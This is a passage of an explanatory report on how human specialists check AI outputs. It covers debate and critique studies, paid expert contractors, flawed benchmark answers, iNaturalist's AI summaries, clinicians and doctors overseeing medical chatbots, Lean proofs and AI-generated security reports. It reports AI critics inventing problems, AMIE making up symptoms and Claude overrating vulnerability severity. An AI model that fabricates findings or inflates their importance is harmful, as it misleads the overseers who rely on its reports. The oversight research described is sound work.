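This is good evidence that people can learn something from a debate, but the single adviser was a weak comparison. It argued for the wrong answer half the time because the researchers told it to, whereas a company's model would normally argue for the answer it thought was right. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of the same questions right before seeing any debate, so people could have done far better by asking it and believing the reply. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can safely trust a model's reply, and questions with known answers can only partly imitate those cases.

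Debate can make a cheaper, weaker AI judge less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the small Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably solve the problem. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite was true when the panel was made up of different models.

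An AI can also criticise an answer and leave the person to judge the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) also had people judge critiques of critiques. On difficult maths questions, people alone got 44% right and a Qwen model alone got 63%. People got 69% when they could compare two of the model's answers, 70% when they also saw critiques of those answers, and 66% with another layer of critique. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing the answers.

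Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses methods like these in production.

AI help can also lead several judges to make the same mistake, as an app's suggestion can on iNaturalist. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four reviewers the same AI-written critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to prove much, but if the critique had overlooked a serious error, all four could have missed it.

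A company that gives its specialists an AI assistant could ask for their verdict first and show them the assistant's comments afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to commit to an answer before seeing it. The company would also have a record of what each specialist thought without help.

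## Recruiting, paying and keeping specialists

A company can use these methods only if specialists agree to work for it and keep working carefully. iNaturalist's identifiers check for free, but AI companies generally pay, and by 2026 a large industry was recruiting people for them.

### Where AI companies find specialists

Contracting firms such as Mercor, one of the best known, recruit professionals to work on AI companies' projects. According to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers, and Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

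According to the feature, software can test whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like, usually as rubrics.

Advertised pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count of advertised rates, shows that in early December the typical rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work specialists get.

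OpenAI's Stagecraft project comes closest to recruiting specialists in rare subjects. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the contracting firm Handshake AI were paying 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour, across hundreds of occupations including soil science, animal husbandry and commercial flying. The freelancers invent realistic tasks from their jobs. Handshake reviews each task twice, and OpenAI then reviews it once. With 400 occupations, there would be about eight to ten people for each. But a soil scientist is a generalist compared with someone who knows one genus of flies, and these freelancers mainly write tasks instead of checking answers to other people's questions.

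*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of other contractors, working for OpenAI, who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. They choose their tasks from a dashboard, a kind of pull routing. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

OpenAI leaves out usernames and runs conversations through software that removes personal details, but it acknowledges that the software can miss "uncommon identifiers". This would be a bigger problem with specialists, because if only a dozen people study a genus, a specialist who reads a detailed question about it may well guess who asked.

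Direct hiring is harder to see from outside, and some companies combine it with contracting. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside experts reviewed a set of exam questions for the Chinese company Alibaba, whose own experts then made the final decisions.

Academic projects can offer specialists credit as well as money. For the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited researchers to submit difficult questions. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors as authors. An academic can put that authorship on a CV, whereas a contractor on a confidential project may not know which company the work is for.

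### Screening and short projects

凤凰网 reports on a former marketing writer, given the pseudonym Katya. She saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and closed the page because it looked like a scam. Weeks later, still out of work, she was interviewed for Mercor by an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

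Katya joined several hundred people writing example questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours. She liked the work, but the project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later told everyone it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed. This time she rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Afraid this project would disappear too, she worked until she had to sleep.

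An interview about a CV can show that someone has probably done a job, but measuring how often they would notice a wrong fact in a chatbot's answer takes test outputs with known errors. Two-day projects also make it hard to build the track record that other methods of scoring expertise rely on. Someone who doesn't know whether they will have work next week has a strong reason to accept tasks outside their field and to keep working when tired.

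### Reviewers who use AI

A contractor can also paste the task into a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that contracting firms working for OpenAI fired several people for this. One contractor said colleagues lost their jobs over it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work.

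Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it catches. Some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so the firms pay other contractors to look for offenders. These reviewers may not use AI either, even for translation or grammar. An internal document also bans AI-detection software as unreliable, and tells reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

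Speed is an unreliable way to tell a specialist from a reviewer who is using a chatbot. Someone who knows *Thaspium* could reject ChatGPT's answer about its hairs in under a minute, and someone copying the question into a chatbot might take just as long. Test outputs would distinguish the two better, provided they contain errors that current chatbots miss.

Hidden AI use by specialists is especially damaging on rare subjects. The company pays for a judgement that doesn't depend on a model, but gets another model's output labelled as a specialist's. If both models make the same mistake, the human check seems to confirm it. The AI assistance described earlier is different because the company provides it and knows about it.

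A fourth contractor told Cox they rated answers at random, and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers. That is probably right for common subjects. If honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and one rater in 20 always picks the answer an honest rater would reject, overall accuracy falls only to 77%. But a rare subject may have only one reviewer, and if that reviewer is a saboteur, 80% of the choices would be wrong.

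### What expert review let through

Humanity's Last Exam suggests how many errors experts can miss even when nobody is cheating. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, science, the humanities and other fields. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and experts then reviewed them. The reviewers didn't have to check a question's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

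FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used experts and its own software to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

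One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another official answer was that adult snakeflies, a small group of predatory insects, feed on nectar. FutureHouse found reports of this for related insects but not for snakeflies. A reviewer with five minutes and no knowledge of snakeflies could easily have approved that answer.

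In reply, the organisers ran their own checks. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They said the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap may therefore come from how each group decided that a question was faulty. Some of the disagreements will also be real scientific disputes or mistakes by the new reviewers. Still, 18% is high for an exam answer key, because if all of those answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 82%.

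The way the organisers selected questions probably made matters worse. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so the question looks hard. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and models give the official answer to 90% of the sound ones but never to a faulty one:

| | Sound questions | Questions with a wrong official answer | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
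| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Models "fail" | 95 | 50 | 34% |

Choosing only questions that models fail raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 34%, even though nobody has made new mistakes. An AI company would have the same problem if it paid specialists for each error they found in its model. Some of the reported errors would be the specialists' own, so a second specialist would have to check them.

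Alibaba's later check was far more thorough. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge all 2,500 questions and ran several models on each question eight times. In-house experts then made the decisions and approved only 668 questions unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions that seemed fixable, and in-house experts chose or combined these repairs to produce 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, and the team labelled each with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

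The 73% includes questions repaired for unclear wording or notation, and uncertain questions, some of which may be fine, so it isn't the share of original answers that were wrong. On questions with a faulty problem or answer, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs. That suggests the repairs were mostly right, although the experts had seen models' answers while making them, so the scores aren't a fully independent check.

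Careful checking may not be prohibitively expensive. Paying experts $100 to spend an hour on each of the final 2,500 questions would have cost $250,000, half of the prize pool.

### Why identifiers work for nothing

Nearly 2,500 prolific identifiers answered an iNaturalist survey in December 2025, and their leading motive for identifying was to learn. Commenters in *Blog Post Discussion* understood that iNaturalist had surveyed only people with at least 2,000 identifications, so the results give little information about people who tried identifying and soon gave up.

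One identifier offered to teach another some species in exchange for help with their own records, so that each would have someone who could confirm their identifications. An AI company could pay a specialist who is the only reviewer on a subject to spend some hours teaching a second one.

The same discussion shows what drives volunteers away. One user had cut identifying to a minimum because beginners were getting the Research Grade label just by agreeing with the first suggestion. Another wrote that the site loses some identifiers because its notifications are unmanageable. Several gave up on records whose photos took too long to load, in one case 30 seconds or more. eBird's reviewers spend about half a minute on a record, so a delay like that would roughly double the time each one takes.

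### The Google grant

On June 10, 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools for identification. iNaturalist wanted the tools to explain why its image-recognition software suggested a species, and the announcement implied that the explanations would draw on identifiers' comments.

Many iNaturalist users were furious about a Google AI grant. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* describes objections to the energy and water that AI uses, and fears that it would spread false identification tips. Some users worried that people would treat the AI as an authority and value professional taxonomists less. Some said they would delete their accounts.

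iNaturalist apologised for communicating badly. It promised not to replace its system of human identification or give Google special access to users' data, and said it would drop the demo if it proved unhelpful or too flawed. Scott Loarie, the executive director, wrote that there was "no way" the site would release "AI generated slop". Some users still weren't satisfied, because iNaturalist hadn't made clear whether or how it would use generative AI.

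iNaturalist went ahead more cautiously. Staff first tried the idea on their own comments, then asked experienced identifiers for permission to use theirs. Twenty-eight identifiers and four staff members took part. The filtering described earlier left 173 species, and the demo used the top 150. iNaturalist said it first removed comments of fewer than five words. It then kept only comments on records identified to species or subspecies, and left out some species, including humans, cats and dogs. After that, it removed comments of fewer than ten words.

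Keeping only those records threw away advice on records that people could identify only to genus. A comment such as "nobody can separate these two species from a photo" would often appear on such a record, and it might be the most useful thing a specialist could tell a beginner.

### What specialists thought of the summaries

The demo appeared in December 2025, separate from the main site, with the original comments beneath each summary. Some specialists liked it. One contributor said it did well at distinguishing two California newts that are often confused. The *Lucilia* specialist mentioned earlier expected the remaining problems to shrink once the demo had more comments to draw on. Even some people who disliked the summaries valued the demo for finding useful comments buried in old records.

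The subtler errors often came from missing context. The newt contributor also described a garter snake that nearly always has a red head on the California coast. The species looks quite different on the east coast, where advice about its scales still holds but advice about its colour doesn't. Another user cited a caddisfly that people can recognise by colour in Sonoma County, California, but only by finer anatomy elsewhere. In these cases the original comment is correct, and the mistake is applying it too widely. The ladybird tip described at the start had a similar gap, because it came from comments comparing the species with a different genus and didn't rule out its closest relatives.

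iNaturalist asked people to vote the summaries and the comments behind them up or down. A vote like that can't express "overconfident". If a tip is true in California and the summary presents it as true everywhere, a vote down suggests that the tip is wrong, while a vote up endorses the exaggeration. One user called the options "blandly ambiguous", and another couldn't see how iNaturalist would use the results. It would have learned more from a few specific choices, such as "wrong", "true only in some places" and "leaves out a similar species", with space for a correction.

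Few people seem to have voted. One user on iNaturalist's forum noticed very little feedback and asked whether nobody there could check the summary for eastern poison ivy, one of the best-known plants in the eastern United States. The votes went to a separate dashboard for staff to use in the next round of updates, so they didn't change the page straight away.

The demo's future is unclear. One outsider, a forum user who had watched iNaturalist present it at an event for the grant programme, guessed that this version would never reach the main site, partly because the presentation moved so quickly to a much more distant idea. iNaturalist had described the demo as a first exploration of several possible approaches.

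### Why specialists take part or refuse

Pay brings people in. Katya took the work because she had no job and needed somewhere to live. But pay doesn't guarantee careful work, as the contractor who sabotaged ratings shows. It may also do little to attract the people a company most needs on rare subjects, who often have other jobs and already share their expertise for free because they enjoy it.

Learning is harder for an AI company to offer. Citizen science identifiers see new organisms and get corrections from people who know more, while specialists who check chatbot answers mostly read mistakes about things they already know. The work would be more interesting if they could see how well the model performs across their field and what other specialists said about the same answers, but project confidentiality tends to prevent this.

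Credit and control seem to matter a lot to the naturalists. Users liked being able to click through from a summary to the comment behind it, and one thought this would encourage them to write more useful comments. Several wanted a wiki, where they could edit the text directly. One of them saw no reason to spend time reviewing "automated output over which community members have so little control".

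Most of the people iNaturalist contacted for its first accuracy experiment took part, whereas the summaries apparently got very few votes from much the same community. This could be because a correction in the experiments improved a real record under the identifier's own name, while a vote on a summary only went into a dashboard. But many users also opposed generative AI on principle, and iNaturalist invited people to the experiments personally, so the comparison can't show how much better a well-designed voting system would have done.

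Users also argued about consent. The demo used only volunteers' comments, but some users wanted a promise that any larger version would do the same. Another replied that everybody had already consented by accepting the site's terms of use. That may be legally right, but relying on it is a poor way to keep volunteers. They can leave, and one had already decided to delete their account by the end of the year.

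The fear of training a replacement is strongest among people who have already been replaced. Katya lost her marketing work to ChatGPT and then helped train a model to do that work. An identifier who mostly sorts unknown records felt less motivated each time they read that AI was better or faster. Another user replied that AI might free them for more valuable work. A model that can identify members of an obscure genus could spare a specialist tedious requests for help, or it could give a museum one less reason to employ them. A company can't honestly promise which will happen, but it can tell specialists what it will use their judgements for and let them refuse some uses, such as training, while agreeing to others, such as testing.

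### What a small panel would cost

Suppose a company covers 300 narrow fields with three specialists each, so that two can judge every output separately and the third can settle disagreements. Each of the 900 specialists works two hours a week for 48 weeks, or 86,400 hours altogether. Recruiting and testing cost $1,000 per person, and administration adds 25% to the pay. All of these figures are assumptions, but the lowest and highest hourly rates below match Stagecraft's minimum and the advertised rate for civil rights attorneys:

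| Hourly rate | Specialists' pay | Recruiting and testing | Administration | Total for the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4.3 million | $0.9 million | $1.1 million | $6.3 million |
| $100 | $8.6 million | $0.9 million | $2.2 million | $11.7 million |
| $400 | $34.6 million | $0.9 million | $8.6 million | $44.1 million |

The middle estimate is small next to the billions that AI companies have spent on professionals' work. If each review takes 12 minutes and the third specialist has to settle one output in five, the panel could check about 196,000 outputs a year, or roughly 650 per field. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day would produce about 1,900 times as many outputs as the whole panel could check.

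Three hundred fields would also have to be fairly broad, because each would cover more than 300 of the 100,000 rare subjects in the earlier example. Giving every subject its own three specialists on the same terms would cost about $3.9 billion a year and require 300,000 specialists, many more than exist.

Replacing specialists who leave costs little in this budget. If a third of them left each year, recruiting and testing 300 replacements would add $300,000. But the replacements would have no track record, and in some fields there would be nobody to recruit. Paying the current specialist to teach a successor would be slower, but in those fields it may be the only way to keep a reviewer.

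## Specialists checking frontier models in medicine, mathematics and software

Far more people specialise in medicine, mathematics and software than in blowflies, and specialists in all three fields already check frontier models' outputs. The fields differ in how conclusive a check can be. A doctor may never learn for certain what was wrong with a patient, but a mathematician can settle whether a proof is valid by going through it, and a programmer can run the code and see what happens.

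### Rare conversations about mental health

Some people show signs of psychosis while talking to ChatGPT, mention suicide, or grow unhealthily attached to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians, from a standing network of nearly 300, helped to improve the chatbot's replies to them. The clinicians wrote ideal replies, advised on guidelines and rated what the models produced. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing an updated GPT-5 with older models:

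| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in undesirable replies from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

Only about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so clinicians need software to find them. OpenAI accepts that the software will flag some harmless messages, and because real cases are so rare, these false alarms may well outnumber them. OpenAI also picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the last column applies to hard cases rather than typical chats.

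Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this is only moderately good. If every reply has a right verdict, one of the two clinicians is wrong whenever they disagree, so even at 77% agreement the average clinician would be wrong at least 11.5% of the time. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of replies, so the clinicians can still show which model is better overall. The mistakes matter more when one verdict decides how a model should handle an unusual case.

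OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the clinicians' work went into an update released on October 3, 2025. No clinician approves ChatGPT's replies before these users see them. OpenAI built automated tests from its guidelines, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On the self-harm and suicide test, the updated GPT-5 scored 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. As with HealthBench, OpenAI can rerun these tests on every new model without taking up more of the clinicians' time.

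OpenAI did not say how long a review took, but some must take much longer than others. In later work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI noted that the signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A clinician who saw only the last message and its reply could easily miss them.

### Doctors who approve an AI's proposals

Google has tested a version of AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, in which a doctor checks the AI's medical advice before the patient sees it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, g-AMIE, which interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads these alongside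 the full transcript, edits them if necessary, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed 60 cases in which actors played the patients. For comparison, the actors also saw less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who followed the same restrictions as g-AMIE. The reviewers didn't know who or what had done each interview. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases.

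When other doctors compared the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits, they found that the edits had improved four of the 60 cases and made 13 worse. This is partly because g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was already right in 82% of cases, according to an automated grader, which left little for the reviewers to fix. The reviewers also shortened its long notes, sometimes removing the reasons for a diagnosis, and the doctors who judged the edits may have preferred the longer version. But those doctors approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, so they disagreed about more than length.

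The reviewers were much better at correcting facts that g-AMIE had made up, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned. They could check the note against the transcript, which showed what the patient had said. In interviews afterwards, reviewers described the reading and editing as hard work.

Vedadi and colleagues also describe ASHABot, a chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India. When it can't answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on an answer, and their work improves the system's knowledge over time. The nurse-midwives therefore spend time only on questions the chatbot doesn't answer, but this means nobody reviews the ones it answers confidently but wrongly.

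In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 real patients chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version could suggest possible diagnoses directly to patients, so a doctor watched each chat live by screen sharing, ready to stop it.

The seven doctors who shared this job never had to stop a chat. They added to a chat three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study also left out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems, where stops might be more common.

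The patient's own doctor was meant to read the transcript or a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they reported that they had no chance to do so. A check that relies on a busy person finding time may not happen, and the AI's output will not show that it was missed.

Checking whether AMIE was right took even longer. Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors went through the patient's records to establish a final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 88 of 98 cases and at the top in 55. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE's list was compared with another doctor's best judgement. Many of these patients had probably just got better.

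### The Erdős problems site

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that collects the huge number of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anybody can comment on a problem or propose a solution. The site labels many problems "open", which means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. An open problem may therefore have been solved decades ago in a paper that nobody there has read.

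Overlooking that distinction led to an embarrassing mistake in October 2025. A mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed to an existing solution. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post.

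The mistake was about whether the results in those papers were new, not about the mathematics, and Bloom could spot it immediately because he knew what "open" meant on his own site. Searching the literature is still useful. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since that October, mostly by finding old solutions. But AI's record on the hardest problems is much shorter. For a test by the research group Epoch AI, Bloom picked the problems still open in August 2026 that seemed most difficult and interesting, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of that quality.

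People check each other's arguments in the comments. Quanta Magazine describes how a mathematician named van Doorn posted progress on a problem, worked out without AI. Later that day Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, replied that the argument had a flaw. The exchange that convinced Tao otherwise was quick because van Doorn understood the argument and could defend it. Someone who posts a proof written by AI may not be able to do that, and the reader then has to work out alone whether an apparent gap is real.

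A famous result gets much more attention than an obscure one. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of *n* points on a flat surface. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, eventually staying below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 and every other power of *n* with a fixed exponent above 1.

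No single drawing could disprove this, because the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. The mathematicians had to check a general argument covering larger and larger sets of points. Some disproofs are far easier to check. In 1966 Lander and Parkin disproved a conjecture of Euler's with one equation:

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Finding these numbers took a computer search, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them in a minute. A long argument cannot be checked so quickly. Journals often rely on one or two referees for a paper, and very few results will attract nine careful readers.

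### What Lean checks and what it leaves

Lean is a programming language that can replace much of this reading. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of a theorem in Lean, then a proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A tired human reader may accept a routine-looking step without checking it, but the kernel checks every step the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

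The reader can then skip the proof and concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter. They still need care, because the kernel can't detect that a statement differs from what the mathematician meant. Suppose a question asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that

*a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

where *a*! means 1 × 2 × … × *a*. If *a* equals *n*, the two sides are identical, so any *b* will do. A mathematician would realise that the question was meant to exclude this, but Lean would accept the trivial answer.

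Lean's conventions can also change a question. With ordinary counting numbers, Lean treats 4 − 10 as 0 instead of −6. That makes *a* = 2, *b* = 2 and *n* = 10 a valid answer in Lean, although on paper the last factor would be the factorial of a negative number, which doesn't exist. The reader also has to check that the author hasn't simply assumed the difficult part, which is fairly easy because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof.

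Erdős problem 728, which is also about factorials, shows how much can depend on the way a problem is stated. Tao reported that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt, and "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. Lean can't work out what Erdős meant or look for earlier solutions, so people had to do both. They needed to know what he meant before they could tell whether the AI had answered the question. Their search found similar results proved by similar methods, but not this one.

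Epoch AI published a Lean statement of each conjecture in its test. Specialists then need to check each statement only once, and a computer can judge every attempt by every model. As with a rubric, a mistake in the statement affects every attempt, but one statement is easier to check thoroughly than hundreds of proofs.

### A security team with too many reports

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. People all over the world send its maintainers reports of possible security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, seven experienced maintainers assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, explains what this involves. Stenberg, who founded curl, has to verify the claim and judge how serious it is, then write a fix and work out when the flaw entered the code.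 After that come a detailed public notice and discussions with the reporter and the rest of the team.

During 2025, the team received a flood of nonsense reports written by AI. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes what Stenberg tried. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

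The nonsense reports then practically disappeared, but the work increased. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that by April the team was again confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were good. By May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. If the confirmation rate stayed similar, the number of real flaws to fix rose by the same factor, and there were also far more plausible mistakes to rule out.

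Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on these reports, and in July the maintainers stopped accepting them for a month. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the front page of his blog, reports that the maintainers felt immediate relief and went back to parts of the code they had neglected. No emergency came up, although Stenberg couldn't be sure that nobody had exploited a flaw during the break.

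In October curl began asking people to post reports of less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them. This moved curl from a system like iRecord's appointed verifiers towards one like iNaturalist's open discussion, though the maintainers still make the final decision. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. The drawback is that minor flaws become public before the team has fixed them.

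### Checking reports before sending them

Anthropic uses Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software, and pays six outside security firms to check the findings. The firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real and agreed that 62.4% were high or critical.

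Anthropic (2026) gives newer totals, up to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms had examined only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports at a pace maintainers can handle. But 63% of the findings that reached maintainers had not gone through the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive findings straight away. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

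The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this rate isn't directly comparable with curl's 15–16%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, whereas curl's includes only reports that its own team accepts as vulnerabilities.

A batch of reports that curl received in November 2026 shows how much this matters. It came from OSS Scanner, a separate Anthropic service that scans open-source projects on request. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

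| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Following the advice in the one report that was completely wrong would have introduced the flaw it warned about. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure somewhat. The outside firms also prioritize the most serious findings, so more of theirs would probably have met curl's standard.

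Severity ratings show a similar gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate because Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since fixes take time and Anthropic may withdraw an entry just because someone edited its details. But in November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

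A security firm can run the code and see that it fails, but the maintainers can better judge whether anyone would use the program in a way that triggers the failure. Stenberg complains that AI often finds combinations of settings that no real user would choose. Recognizing these takes knowledge of curl as well as security, and only a handful of people know curl well enough.

Specialists still need to check a model's output even when a skilled person is using it. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) mentions a security engineer who spent a week on curl in June, presumably using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. At the time of writing, the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

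### What checking costs compared with producing

These fields are easier to compare if we divide the cost of checking an output by the cost of producing it. The figures below are invented, except that the doctor who reviews a case afterwards takes 60% of the time of a full consultation, as Vedadi and colleagues found. They assume that a consultation lasts 20 minutes and that every specialist costs $100 an hour:

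| Output and check | Computing cost | Specialists' time | Cost of checking | Checking ÷ producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical interview, doctor watches live | $1 | 20 minutes | $33 | 33 |
| Medical interview, doctor reviews it afterwards | $1 | 12 minutes | $20 | 20 |
| Long proof, nine mathematicians read it | $1,000 | 180 hours | $18,000 | 18 |
| Long proof in Lean, one mathematician checks the statement | $3,000 | 5 hours | $500 | 0.2 |
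| Vulnerability report without a working demonstration | $10 | 3 hours | $300 | 30 |
| Vulnerability report with one | $20 | 1 hour | $100 | 5 |

Writing proofs in Lean reduces the work of checking them the most. The AI has to do more work to produce the proof, because it must spell out every step, but this saves specialists far more work in reading it. They save less if the definitions are long or nobody is sure what the original question meant.

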